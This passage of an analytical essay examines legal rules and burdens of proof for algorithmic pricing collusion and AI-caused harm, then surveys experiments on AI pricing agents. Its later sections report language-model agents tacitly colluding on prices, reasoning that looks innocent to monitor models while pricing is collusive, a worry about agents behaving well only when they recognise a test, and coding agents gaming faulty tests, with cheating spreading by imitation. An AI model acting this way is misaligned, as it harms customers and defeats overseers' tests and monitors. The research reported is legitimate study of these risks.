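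The sentence covers a complaint for any violation of the Act, whether or not the violation involved software, so it also helps someone who accuses two bakers of fixing the price of bread by telephone.

It isn't clear how much difference the rule makes. The California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), a staff analysis of the bill, claims that since *Twombly* federal law has required plaintiffs to allege facts that rule out independent conduct. That overstates *Twombly*, though some federal courts have read it that way. Cleary Gottlieb's *California's Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) reports that a state Senate committee wanted to remove the need for plus factors, but says the final wording probably doesn't depart far from federal law. A judge could still decide that matching prices alone don't make an agreement plausible.

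The rule probably matters most when the plaintiff has some evidence of an agreement and the defendant has a good innocent explanation, as with the two hardware shop owners who had dinner together and signed up with the same pricing company. A judge who required facts tending to exclude tacit collusion would dismiss the customer's complaint. Under AB 325, a judge who finds the agreement plausible has to let the customer go on to discovery.

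An early draft went much further and would have presumed an agreement in certain situations, according to the bill's history in CalMatters' *AB 325* (2025). One was when a company distributed a pricing program to two or more businesses, intending them to use it to set prices in the same or a related market, and they did use it. Almost any supplier of pricing software to competing shops does this, so the presumption would have applied to much ordinary business. The legislature dropped the presumption.

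### Coercion without a conspiracy

AB 325 also created an offence that requires no agreement between competitors. It is unlawful to use or distribute a "common pricing algorithm" while coercing someone else to adopt the price the algorithm recommends. The term covers any method that two or more businesses use and that draws on competitors' data, public or private, to influence prices. A business that uses only its own data in its own program is unaffected.

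This spares plaintiffs the hardest problem in price-fixing cases, which is telling an agreement from tacit collusion. But they have to prove coercion, which the statute doesn't define. Cleary Gottlieb quotes the Senate committee as having in mind someone who "imposes negative consequences" for refusing the price. A supplier that cut off a shop's software for charging too little would presumably qualify. Giving hotels a bad score for overriding the program, as Cendyn allegedly did, is a much less clear case. Morgan Lewis, in *California's Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Amendments to the Cartwright Act Take Effect* (2026), interprets the offence as aimed at whoever pushes the prices on others, which would exclude most ordinary users of the software.

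### Does the rule bind federal courts?

A federal court hearing a state-law claim applies the state's substantive law but follows federal procedure. The requirements for what a complaint must contain seem procedural, and they are already covered by a federal rule, Rule 8, which *Twombly* interpreted.

The Supreme Court faced a similar conflict in *Shady Grove* (2010), where New York law barred a class action that the federal rules allowed. The Court allowed the class action to proceed, but the majority disagreed on why. Justice Scalia, writing for four justices, thought the federal rule controlled. Justice Stevens supplied the fifth vote but thought that some state procedural rules must apply in federal court because they help to define the right. Under Scalia's approach, Rule 8 would probably displace AB 325's pleading rule. Under Stevens's, plaintiffs could argue that the pleading rule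 is part of the right to sue under California's statute because California attached it to that statute alone. Morgan Lewis see considerable doubt that the rule will apply in federal court and think that more plaintiffs may sue in state court as a result.

Plaintiffs may not be able to stay in state court, because federal law lets defendants move most class actions worth more than $5 million to federal court if the two sides come from different states. The new rule is therefore least certain to apply in the biggest cases, those against national companies on behalf of millions of Californians.

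### The suit over Kalibrate

On 22 June 2026, three California drivers sued Kalibrate, which sells fuel-pricing software, along with Marathon, BP, Circle K, Walmart and other companies whose petrol stations allegedly use it. ArentFox Schiff's *California’s New Algorithmic Pricing Law Is Focus of Gas Station Antitrust Lawsuit* notes that the drivers sued only under California's Cartwright Act, whereas earlier suits over pricing software relied mainly on the federal Sherman Act. The drivers nevertheless filed in federal court in Sacramento, so a judge may have to decide whether AB 325's pleading rule applies there.

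The drivers' complaint in *Joel Casciani, Paola Hartman, and Crystal Turnbough vs. Knowledge Support Systems, Inc* relies largely on Kalibrate's own marketing. Kalibrate told stations to "avoid a race to the bottom" and warned that a price cut could trigger a "downward spiral". Its software allegedly has an option to start or follow a "restoration", in which nearly every station in an area raises its price sharply at about the same time. The complaint also alleges that Kalibrate showed potential customers their rivals' confidential sales volumes during product demonstrations, and that its users leave as many as 90% of pricing decisions to the software.

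Some of these allegations are stronger than others. A station can follow a rival's price increase without agreeing to anything, so a button for following increases is consistent with tacit collusion. A button for starting them is more suspicious, but a price leader acting alone might want one too. The alleged use of confidential sales volumes is harder to explain innocently, because a station would normally have little reason to let its rivals see them unless it expected something in return. Pooling confidential data was also the main difference between the two hotel cases.

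The alleged overcharge averages about 6 cents a gallon, rising to 30 cents where many stations use such software. According to the complaint, each extra cent costs California drivers $134 million a year. That figure covers every gallon sold in the state, but Daily Journal's *Lawsuit claims AI helped drive up California gas prices* (2026) puts the defendants' share at about 10% of California's stations. If those stations sell average amounts, each extra cent they charge costs drivers about $13 million a year, and 6 cents costs about $80 million. The total would be larger if other stations raised their prices in response.

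In the local markets that the complaint lists, the defendants control between 26% and 41% of the stations. In the desert town of Victorville, they have 17 of 52. Some of the other 35 may also be Kalibrate customers. If they aren't, the defendants seem to be in a weak position to raise prices, since drivers could go to those stations instead. The complaint names ten unknown companies as additional defendants because Kalibrate keeps most of its customer list secret, and the drivers can't get the list without discovery.

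Besides relying on the new pleading rule, the lawyers included a section in the complaint on plus factors, including motive and action against self-interest, which should help if the judge applies federal standards. They also maintain that AB 325's ban on using algorithms in a conspiracy only restated existing law. That matters because, as Rico (2026) reports in *Gas station owners have found a use case for AI, lawsuit says*, the proposed class goes back to June 2022, more than three years before AB 325 took effect. By early December 2026, no ruling on the complaint had appeared.

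### When silence counts as taking part

An earlier case, *Eturas*, applied European competition law to shared software. Eturas ran an online booking system that many Lithuanian travel agencies used. In August 2009, it sent the agencies a message through the system saying it would cap online discounts at 3%. It then changed the software to apply the cap automatically. An agency could still offer a bigger discount, but only by taking extra technical steps. The Lithuanian competition authority fined Eturas and 30 agencies, although there was little evidence that most of the agencies had done more than keep using the system.

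In 2016, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the authority could not prove an agency knew about the message just by showing that it had been sent, because that would conflict with the presumption of innocence. Other objective and consistent evidence could support a presumption that the agency had read it. But the agency had to have a realistic chance to rebut that presumption, for instance by showing that it never received the message or opened that part of the system only later.

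If an agency did know, the court could presume that it had taken part in a concerted practice, the EU term for coordination that falls short of an agreement. The agency could rebut this too, by showing that it had publicly distanced itself from the cap, reported it to the authorities, or systematically given discounts above 3%. The Court accepted that an agency might not know who else had received the message, so a clear objection sent to Eturas would count as distancing.

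An American court following *Interstate Circuit* might reach a similar result, but it would infer an agreement from all the evidence, and the plaintiff would keep the burden of persuasion throughout. In *Eturas*, an agency that knew about the cap and stayed silent lost unless it could produce evidence in its favour.

The rule is demanding, but it is unlikely to deter much useful business, because an agency that wanted to compete could protect itself with one email. An agency that knew of the cap and wanted it would be reluctant to object, since that might persuade the others not to go along. Silence is therefore reasonably good evidence that an agency went along with the cap, as long as it read the message.

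That condition will be harder to apply when AI agents read the messages. If a travel agency had left its inbox to a program that accepted the cap without telling anyone, a court would have to decide whether the program's receipt of the message counted as the agency's knowledge, which *Eturas* doesn't settle. If receipt by a program doesn't count, companies can avoid the presumption by keeping staff out of the inbox.

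### Defective products in Europe

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers physical and similar harm and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 directive it replaces. An older product counts as new if somebody substantially modifies it after that date, which can happen through a software update or an AI system's continued learning.

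Member states must write the directive into national law by the same date, 9 December 2026. This matters to claimants because a person generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. In a country that misses the deadline, a claimant has to rely on existing national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows.

Suppose an AI system controls a family's boiler. While they are away in January, the heating goes off, a pipe freezes and bursts, and the house floods. The family has to prove that the system was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. They don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. But the records that would explain why the heating went off are on the manufacturer's servers.

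The directive helps them first with disclosure. If the family presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, such as an app history showing that the system switched off the boiler on a freezing night, the court must order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The order has to be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The court can also require the manufacturer to present its evidence in a form that people can easily understand, rather than as a million lines of logs. If the manufacturer doesn't comply with the disclosure order, the court presumes that the product was defective.

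A court must also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal use. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect.

The provision that matters most for AI applies when disclosure isn't enough, for example when the manufacturer has handed over everything and the family's expert still can't say why the model switched the boiler off. The court must then presume a defect, causation or both if proof is excessively difficult, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity, and the family shows that whichever it wants presumed is likely. Under the directive's preamble, machine learning is an example of such complexity, and a claimant shouldn't have to explain how an AI system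 works to show that proof is difficult. Evidence that the same system turned off the heating in forty other houses that night would probably satisfy the second condition.

If "likely" means more likely than not, the provision works mainly by lowering the standard of proof in countries where it is high. A German judge normally has to be convinced enough of a fact to silence reasonable doubt, though not absolutely certain. If the judge is 65% sure that the heating system was defective, the family would lose under the usual German rule but could win with the presumption. In Ireland, a family that could show this would win even without the presumption, because civil courts there require only a preponderance of the evidence. The directive doesn't define "likely", so national courts may interpret it differently until the Court of Justice settles the meaning.

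The manufacturer can rebut each of these presumptions, for example by showing that a power cut turned off the boiler. But if it understands the model's decision no better than the family does, it can't rebut the presumption, and it pays for the flood because nobody knows what happened. This result is defensible, because the manufacturer chose to sell a product it couldn't explain and is better able than the family to improve the logs, test the system or buy insurance. However, some manufacturers will pay for harm that their products didn't cause.

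### What the withdrawn directive would have added

The Product Liability Directive compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data. It excludes purely financial loss and damage to property used only for business. It applies mostly to manufacturers, while AI often causes harm because somebody used it badly.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to cover claims based on fault. Suppose a bank uses an AI system to assess loans and ignores the developer's instruction to have staff check unusual refusals. A shopkeeper who is refused a loan sues. The shopkeeper may be able to prove that the bank ignored the instruction, but proving that this caused the refusal is much harder. Under the proposal, a court could have presumed that link if the shopkeeper proved the bank's fault, showed that the fault was reasonably likely to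 have influenced the system's output, and proved that the output caused the loss. The bank could have rebutted the presumption. For systems that EU law classes as high-risk, courts could also have ordered defendants to disclose evidence, and would have presumed that a defendant that refused had breached its duty of care.

Under the proposal, the shopkeeper would still have had to prove the bank's fault. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement between the member states and the European Parliament. Claimants like the shopkeeper now depend on national rules about fault and causation, which vary widely.

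### Taking away an excuse

Under California's AB 316, also in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm can't argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

AB 316 creates no presumption against the defendant. If the flooded house were in California, the family would still have to sue on a ground such as negligence or a defective product, and prove each part of the claim. The manufacturer could still argue that the boiler had failed for another reason, that nobody could have foreseen the shutdown, or that the plumber was partly to blame. It couldn't avoid liability by arguing that the software had made its own decision.

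The dispute may therefore move to foreseeability. A manufacturer might accept general responsibility for its system but argue that nobody could have predicted this particular decision. That argument is close to the forbidden defence, but AB 316 expressly preserves evidence about foreseeability, so courts will have to separate the two. A developer who knows that its system regularly does unexpected things may find it hard to argue that the latest one was unforeseeable.

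### A burden that moves back and forth

In American employment law, the burden of proof can shift between worker and employer during a disparate impact case. A worker can bring such a case against a hiring practice that disadvantages a protected group, such as women or an ethnic minority, whether or not the employer intended this. The Supreme Court recognised these claims in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, and Congress later wrote this burden-shifting test into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act.

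Suppose a warehouse company screens applications with a program that passes 50% of men and 30% of women. An applicant first has to prove that a particular practice, here the program, causes the difference. The company then has to prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. It might show that people with high scores stay longer and make fewer mistakes. If it succeeds, the burden returns to the applicant, who can still win by identifying an alternative that would serve the company's needs with less effect on women, if the company refuses to adopt it. For example, the program might predict just as well without marking people down for gaps in employment.

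The second step actually reverses the burden. In the discrimination cases described earlier, where the worker alleges a discriminatory motive, the employer only has to produce a lawful reason, and the worker keeps the burden of persuasion. In *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the same rule to disparate impact. Congress overturned that part of the decision in 1991 and gave the employer the burdens of both production and persuasion. The warehouse company therefore loses if the evidence about the program's value is evenly balanced.

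The test suits software well because each side must supply the evidence it can most easily provide. Outsiders can sometimes measure a difference in results, but the employer knows why it chose the program and whether it works. The requirement to identify a particular practice could have been a serious obstacle, since a model may combine hundreds of factors that nobody can separate. But the statute allows the court to treat a whole decision process as one practice if the applicant shows that its parts can't be separated for analysis.

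European courts have gone further when the process is opaque. In *Danfoss* (1989), a Danish company paid individual supplements that its workers couldn't understand, and the men in two pay grades earned 6.85% more than the women on average. The Court of Justice held that if a pay system totally lacks transparency, and a woman shows that women earn less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer has to prove that the system doesn't discriminate. An employer that can't explain its hiring model might also have to prove that the model doesn't discriminate.

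In April 2025, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. The order did not repeal the statute, so applicants can still sue employers, and sometimes the software supplier as well. In 2024, a federal judge in California let a claim proceed against Workday, whose screening tools many employers use, on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent.

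### How the devices compare

| Device | What the claimant must show | What shifts | How the defendant can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 325, complaints | Facts that make a conspiracy plausible | The case can go on to discovery; nobody presumes a conspiracy | Seek summary judgment, where the exclusion standard still applies |
| AB 325, coercion | The defendant coerced someone into adopting an algorithm's price | Nothing, but the claimant needn't prove a conspiracy | Show that users could refuse without a penalty |
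| *Eturas* | The firm knew about the platform's message | The court can presume that the firm took part | Show that it objected, reported the plan or kept giving bigger discounts |
| Product Liability Directive, disclosure | Evidence that makes the claim plausible | The defendant must disclose, or the court presumes a defect | Disclose, and ask the court to protect trade secrets |
| Product Liability Directive, difficult proof | Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causation is likely | The court presumes whichever of the two is likely, or both | Prove that the product was sound or that something else caused the harm |
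| AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) | Fault, a likely influence on the AI's output, and harm from that output | The court would have presumed that the fault led to the output | Show that the fault did not lead to the output |
| AB 316 | Everything the claim normally requires | Nothing, but the defendant loses one defence | Dispute causation or foreseeability, or blame somebody else |
| Disparate impact | A particular practice causes a difference between groups | The employer must prove job-relatedness and business necessity | Prove both, after which the claimant can propose a less harmful alternative |

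Only some of these devices reverse a burden of persuasion. AB 325, for example, leaves that burden with the plaintiff throughout. The devices also differ in how easily an innocent defendant can clear itself. A travel agency could do so with an email, and an employer can do so with a study of whether its program works. A manufacturer may have no way to do so if nobody can explain its model.

### Weak suits, settlements and trade secrets

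Businesses object that rules like these let weak claims through. The California Chamber of Commerce led the opposition to AB 325, arguing that pricing algorithms are common, useful tools, that existing law already forbade collusion, and that the bill's vague terms would impose heavy costs on honest firms. Some of its criticism became outdated. The Assembly's analysis of the September 2025 version still lists the Chamber's objection to a ban on "nonpublic competitor data", though the legislature had removed that ban by then. But "coerce" remains undefined, and the worry about cost is serious.

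Suppose full discovery costs a defendant $3 million, and a weak suit has a 2% chance of winning $50 million. The suit is worth $1 million on its merits, but the defendant would rationally pay up to $4 million to end it. A companion law to California's AB 325 also raised the maximum criminal fine for a company from $1 million to $6 million, or twice the gain or loss if that is greater, and introduced civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation in cases that public prosecutors bring. Private plaintiffs can still collect triple damages.

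The usual reply is that a suit can look weak at the start only because the defendant holds the evidence, such as the customer list, the code or the internal emails. Kalibrate's unnamed customers are an example. Refusing discovery until the plaintiff has stronger evidence rewards the defendants who keep the most secrets, the same incentive problem that Cen and Alur describe in audits.

The California case over Yardi's rent-setting software, which Yardi won at summary judgment, shows how a court can take both concerns seriously. Inside Class Actions' *California Court Rejects First Algorithmic Price Fixing Case to Reach Summary Judgment* (2025) describes it as the first of its kind to reach that stage. The tenants alleged a "give to get" arrangement, in which landlords gave Yardi their confidential rents and got recommendations based on their competitors' rents. Their complaint survived the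 first challenge. The two sides then agreed to limit the first stage of discovery to whether the program used one client's data to advise another, and Yardi gave the tenants its source code.

In the ruling attached to Alameda County Superior Court's *[Proposed] Final Judgment* (2025), Judge Michael Markman explains that Yardi first had to produce evidence that there was no agreement, because it was asking for summary judgment. Yardi met that requirement with its code, which showed that the program could not use one landlord's confidential data to recommend another's rents. The burden then moved to the tenants, who had to point to evidence tending to exclude independent action and had none. Yardi did collect some competitors' rents by having callers pose as prospective tenants, but Markman thought that taking information from landlords by subterfuge was the opposite of an agreement to share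 it.

The tenants then argued instead that the landlords had conspired just by accepting an invitation to use the same program. Markman rejected this too, because using the same software as a competitor is not in itself an antitrust violation. He called Yardi's "forthright decision to produce its source code" critical to the outcome of the case, which had taken 20 months. Yardi soon offered the code as a defence in a federal case in Washington state (Dixon, 2025, *Yardi Looks To Calif. Win In Wash. Rent-Fixing Suit*).

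Starting with one decisive question greatly reduces the pressure to settle. If that first stage costs $300,000 and reliably clears an innocent defendant, the defendant has little reason to pay much more than that to avoid it. The saving also affects how lenient a pleading rule can be. Suppose a more lenient rule lets in 40 additional suits, 10 sound and 30 weak. With full discovery at $3 million each, the weak suits cost defendants $90 million, or $9 million for every additional sound suit. If the first stage disposes of the weak suits, that figure falls to $0.9 million, which a single successful case about petrol or rents could easily justify.

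Source code is a valuable trade secret, but a company can disclose it to the other side in a lawsuit without publishing it. A judge can limit access to named experts and forbid them to use what they learn for anything else. Disclosure is riskier when the plaintiff is a competitor than when it is a group of tenants or drivers. The Product Liability Directive includes such protection in its disclosure duty, which seems better than letting a company win because its product is secret.

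The Yardi case was unusually well suited to this approach because the tenants' complaint rested on a factual claim that the code could contradict. Code showing that no private data changed hands would weaken the case against Kalibrate but might not end it, since AB 325 also covers programs that use public prices and the drivers make other allegations. Markman's ruling came before AB 325 took effect, but the new pleading rule would not have helped the tenants, because it affects only complaints and theirs had already survived.

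The reply that the defendant holds the evidence is convincing for customer lists, contracts and programs with readable rules, but less so for large learned models. A company that runs such a model can hand over every file it has and still be unable to show why the model raised a price or turned off a boiler. More disclosure won't settle such a case, so the result will depend on which side bears the burden of proof.

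## What experiments show about coordination among AI agents

When nobody can explain why a pricing agent charged what it did, researchers can still observe similar agents in a simulated market. They set the costs and demand, control what each agent sees, and can rerun the market with one thing changed. Experiments can therefore rule out innocent explanations that the two sides in a lawsuit could only argue about.

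Most of the pricing experiments use the market from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). Two firms sell similar products that cost $1 each to make, and both set a new price every round. If each firm chooses the most profitable price given the other's, both charge about $1.47, the competitive price. A single owner of both firms would charge about $1.92, the monopoly price.

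Calvano and colleagues gave each firm a Q-learning program, which learns by trial and error and records how profitable each price has been in each situation. The programs had no way to communicate, yet they consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. When the researchers forced one program to undercut its rival, the rival cut its price too, and then both prices gradually rose again.

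Responses like this can keep prices high without any promise between the firms. With 100 potential customers, each firm earns about $34 a round at the monopoly price and $22 at the competitive price. A firm that drops its price to $1.66 while its rival stays at the monopoly price of $1.92 earns about $41 that round. If the rival then charges the competitive price from then on, the firm that undercut gains $7 once and loses $11 in every later round. Undercutting pays only if the firm values a dollar next round at less than about 39 cents today.

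The experiment rules out rising costs, secret messages and instructions to collude as explanations for the high prices, because the researchers controlled all three. But it doesn't establish that the programs' responses deter undercutting. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning programs in the same market, then switched off learning to examine their behavior. They found the same high prices and, in nearly every pair, the same response to a price cut. But in 960 pairs, a program also lowered its price when its rival's price went up. They calculated that the best possible deviation against each partner raised profit by 17.5% on average. Prices stayed high because the programs never tried the profitable cut, so the result looks more like a shared mistake than deterrence.

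This weakens Sethi's price-cut test for learning programs, because many of them would fail it even though they do not deter anyone from cutting prices. An expert could also test a program by forcing a price up and by pairing it with one it was not trained with. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso re-paired programs from separate training runs, 80% of the price rise disappeared. Customers of the original pairs still overpay, whatever the reason.

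More advanced algorithms may learn to truly deter each other from breaking collusion. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that in some runs, programs more advanced than Q-learning reached collusive strategies that neither side could gain by abandoning, and did so much faster.

### Language models told only to make a profit

Q-learning programs need a long and costly training period, so companies may never use them to set prices. Language models can start at once. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two GPT-4 agents in a market like Calvano's for 300 rounds. Each agent saw up to 100 rounds of past prices along with its own sales and profits, and wrote down plans for its next turn. Its instructions made long-run profit the top priority and didn't mention cooperation or reveal that the competitor was a program.

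The researchers used two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One version repeated that the agent shouldn't do anything to undermine profitability. The other pointed out that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to much higher prices, with profits close to a monopolist's. Agents given the first version already knew that lower prices sell more, and said so when asked. The harmless-looking change in wording therefore affected prices without withholding any information the agents needed.

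Fish and colleagues then rewound the games and replaced an agent's written plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, after which the agent charged substantially more. In the original games, agents also tended to answer a rival's price cut with cuts of their own, which faded over several rounds. A later test with GPT-5.2 again produced high prices.

These agents had never trained together, which rules out the habits that pairs of Q-learning agents develop by doing so. Shared instructions are harder to rule out as a cause of the high prices, because both firms in the main experiment used the same text and the same model, although high prices persisted when the firms used different pricing agents. Mistakes also played some part, since a few pairs settled above the monopoly price, where even a cartel would earn more by charging less.

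### When coordination weakens

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* tested a version of the DeepSeek-R1 model with 32 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It ran each market ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds per run. "Patient" agents were instructed to value future profits almost as much as present ones, and "impatient" agents to care only about the current round.

| Sellers | Average price | Rise over $1.47 |
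|---|---|---|
| Two impatient agents | $1.47 | 0% |
| Two patient agents | $1.80 | 22% |
| One patient and one impatient agent | $1.62 | 10% |
| Two patient agents, one unable to see its rival's past prices | $1.58 | 7% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | $1.58 | 8% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | $1.51 | 2% |
| Two patient agents, one on a 14-billion-parameter model | $1.78 | 21% |
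| Three patient agents | $2.00 | 36% |
| Four patient agents | $1.63 | 11% |
| Five patient agents | $1.51 | 3% |

The impatient pairs serve as a control. They used the same model in the same market and reached the competitive price, so neither arithmetic errors nor the similarity between two copies of a model is enough to explain the patient pairs' prices.

The theory of punishment predicts the effects of patience and data. An impatient seller has no reason to worry about what its rival will do later. A seller that can't see its rival's prices may not notice an undercut, so its threat to respond is weak. If it would notice only one cut in ten, the 39 cents in the earlier calculation rises to 87, and undercutting would be worthwhile for many more sellers.

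The figures for larger markets probably understate the overcharge because the study compares every price with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. Under the study's demand formula, five competing sellers would charge about $1.31, and the five agents charged 15% more than that. Under the same formula, $2.00 is exactly what a single owner of three firms would charge. Coordination weakens with more than three sellers, but five agents still did not compete fully.

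How well differences between agents keep prices down may also depend on the model. With GPT-5-mini, two patient agents charged $2.31, or 57% above the competitive price. Unequal patience reduced the increase only to 36%, and unequal data only to 42%. At $2.31, each firm earns about $24 a round, barely more than under competition, so customers paid much more while the agents' owners gained almost nothing.

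These results can help an overseer decide which markets should start with a higher prior probability of collusion, especially since the overseer can often check the number of sellers and their software before opening an investigation. The percentages are not the probability that a real market is collusive, because the experiments gave agents steady demand and the same rivals for hundreds of rounds.

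Suppose that 100 of 1,000 local markets have two or three sellers with similar agents, and that prices have been coordinated in 40 of those markets and in 27 of the other 900. An overseer then finds evidence in one market that is twelve times as likely under coordination as under competition. If the overseer starts from the overall average of 6.7%, the probability of coordination is 46%. If the overseer starts from the rate for that market's group, the probability is 89% in the first group and 27% in the second. An overseer who used the average would be too slow to act in the first group and too quick in the second.

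Companies that earn more when their agents are similar to their rivals' also have a reason to buy similar agents. A prior for coordination based on today's mix of agents could therefore soon be too low.

### Telling an agent not to collude

A company might try to avoid trouble by adding a sentence that forbids collusion. Riemer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, first on a smaller, 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model and later on GPT-5.4. They measured profit gain on a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the monopoly profit.

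| Model and instructions | Average price | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, maximise profit | $1.67 | 0.44 ± 0.14 |
| DeepSeek-R1, maximise profit and collude | $1.78 | 0.61 ± 0.10 |
| DeepSeek-R1, maximise profit and avoid collusion | $1.90 | 0.19 ± 0.28 |
| GPT-5.4, maximise profit | $1.55 | 0.20 ± 0.16 |
| GPT-5.4, maximise profit and avoid collusion | $1.47 | 0.00 ± 0.04 |

When people told the DeepSeek agents not to collude, the agents raised their price, so customers got no relief. The agents' profit fell, and its margin of error includes zero. These results look more like confusion than collusion. Riemer and colleagues conclude that the agents' tacit collusion persists despite the instruction, though they also say that the instruction made the agents less rational.

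Incompetence could also explain some of the original price rise. The same model seems to overprice even when it has no rival to collude with. It charged $2.14 on average in that setting, but earned more at $1.92 when instructed to maximise demand. And if two agents both charge $1.67, either could gain only about 4% by cutting its price to $1.56, which a weak agent might easily miss.

GPT-5.4's behavior is better evidence of tacit collusion. When told to avoid collusion, it found the competitive price almost exactly, so its higher price under the ordinary instructions is hard to attribute to incompetence. But it also followed the instruction to avoid collusion. GPT-5-mini did too in the fragility study, though two patient agents went too far and cut their prices to $1.04, which would leave a shop almost nothing to pay its rent.

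In another experiment, Riemer and colleagues directly altered the DeepSeek model's internal activity. They took the 50 moments from earlier games that most raised expected profits and the 50 that most lowered them, and measured how the model's internal activity differed between the two groups as it reasoned. They then added or subtracted that difference while the model was writing, a technique called steering. Steering in one direction brought the price to $1.49 and the profit gain to 0.01, while steering in the other brought them to $1.77 and 0.78. A language model that read the agents' reasoning put the chance of collusion at 32% to 34% throughout.

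Riemer and colleagues repeated the test with seven models as judges, and on average the judges' scores didn't follow the agents' behaviour. Steering did change the agents' reasoning in a way that one judge, Llama-3.3-70B, could detect, but its scores moved in the wrong direction. As pricing became more collusive, its scores for collusion fell steadily from 7.6 out of 10 to 3.2.

The result is good evidence that an agent's reasoning can look innocent when its pricing is not. It is weaker evidence about ordinary, unsteered agents. The text an agent writes can also affect the prices it sets, as Fish and colleagues found when they implanted sentences.

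### Should companies have to certify their agents?

Riemer and colleagues argue that investigators can't rely on a company's instructions to its pricing agent or on the agent's reasoning. They would therefore assume that a company using such an agent intends to collude, and require the company to show through tests that the agent prices competitively. The tests would be secret and change often. The agent would face copies of itself as well as collusive and competitive rivals, and would have to price close to the competitive level, so that it couldn't pass just by pricing badly. Giving the agent new instructions or further training would void its certification.

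The paper responds to several objections, the most obvious being that toy markets exaggerate the danger. It notes that real markets often have stable rivals and predictable seasons, which make coordination easier, and that large random swings in demand did not reduce the profit gain in its experiments. This answers the concern about noise but does less to answer the one about market structure, because adding a third seller to the experimental market cut the gain from 0.44 to 0.15.

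Another objection is that people may lawfully collude tacitly. Riemer and colleagues reply that the law tolerates this only because tacit collusion is difficult for people and almost impossible to verify. Their reply, which is close to Sethi's argument, is a good reason to reconsider the rule for machines. Certification would also give courts an order they have lacked, one that a company can follow without ignoring its competitors. But none of this justifies presuming that the company *intends* to collude. The experiments measure what agents charge, and a certification rule can work without any finding about intent.

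Critics who say existing law is inadequate because it depends too heavily on proof of intent or agreement are largely right, given what plaintiffs have to prove. In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) describe how hard it is to tell whether agents meant to coordinate or did so by accident, and warn that harsh penalties could discourage useful cooperation. They add that a developer could escape a penalty by changing 1% of a model's parameters and presenting it as a new agent. Under certification, this would work against the developer, because the new agent would need a new certificate.

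Riemer and colleagues are less convincing when they dismiss technical fixes. They say that agents collude despite explicit instructions, but their results with GPT-5.4 suggest that a one-sentence instruction can work very well. A better objection to such fixes is that a company that profits from high prices has little reason to add the instruction, and an overseer would struggle to check that it had.

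The case for certification is therefore good in some markets and weak in others. Suppose that certifying the agents in one market costs $20,000 and would save customers $200,000 if the agents would otherwise coordinate. Certification is then worthwhile if the chance of coordination is above 10%. In the example of 1,000 local markets, that chance is 40% in the group with few sellers and similar agents and 3% in the rest, so only the first group is worth certifying. Requiring certification for every pricing agent would make a shop with ten competitors pay for it even though the shop poses little risk. The tests would also have to resemble real use closely. Riemer and colleagues warn that an agent might price competitively only when it recognises a test, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests and then polluted on the road.

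### Cheating that spreads without an agreement

Pricing agents benefit from each other's restraint, which makes it hard to tell whether they are coordinating or just behaving alike. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied misconduct that an agent could carry out alone. The agents had to solve programming problems, but one test for each problem expected the wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions prohibited code written to get around particular tests and required agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Vaid ran 17 experiments, each with its design and predictions fixed in advance, on a total of 20,111 agents from six commercial models. Most of the agents used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

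When Vaid had agents work alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each member's code, marked "accepted" if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The agents produced these cheats themselves, so part of the gap could be because some problems were easier to cheat on. To control for this, Vaid planted records that differed only in the number of accepted cheats. Adding one accepted cheat to a record with none raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated.

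The 44% who cheated without seeing an example of cheating were probably responding to their instructions. In the first round of the team experiment, 133 of 408 agents cheated while the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Agents working alone with that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team members without it cheated in 4 of 68. Someone who saw only that about a third of the agents broke the same rule at the same time might well suspect a plan, although the agents had not seen each other's work.

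Agents imitated cheating when they could see each other's code. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each and let every agent see the code of six neighbours, without marking any of it as accepted. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds.

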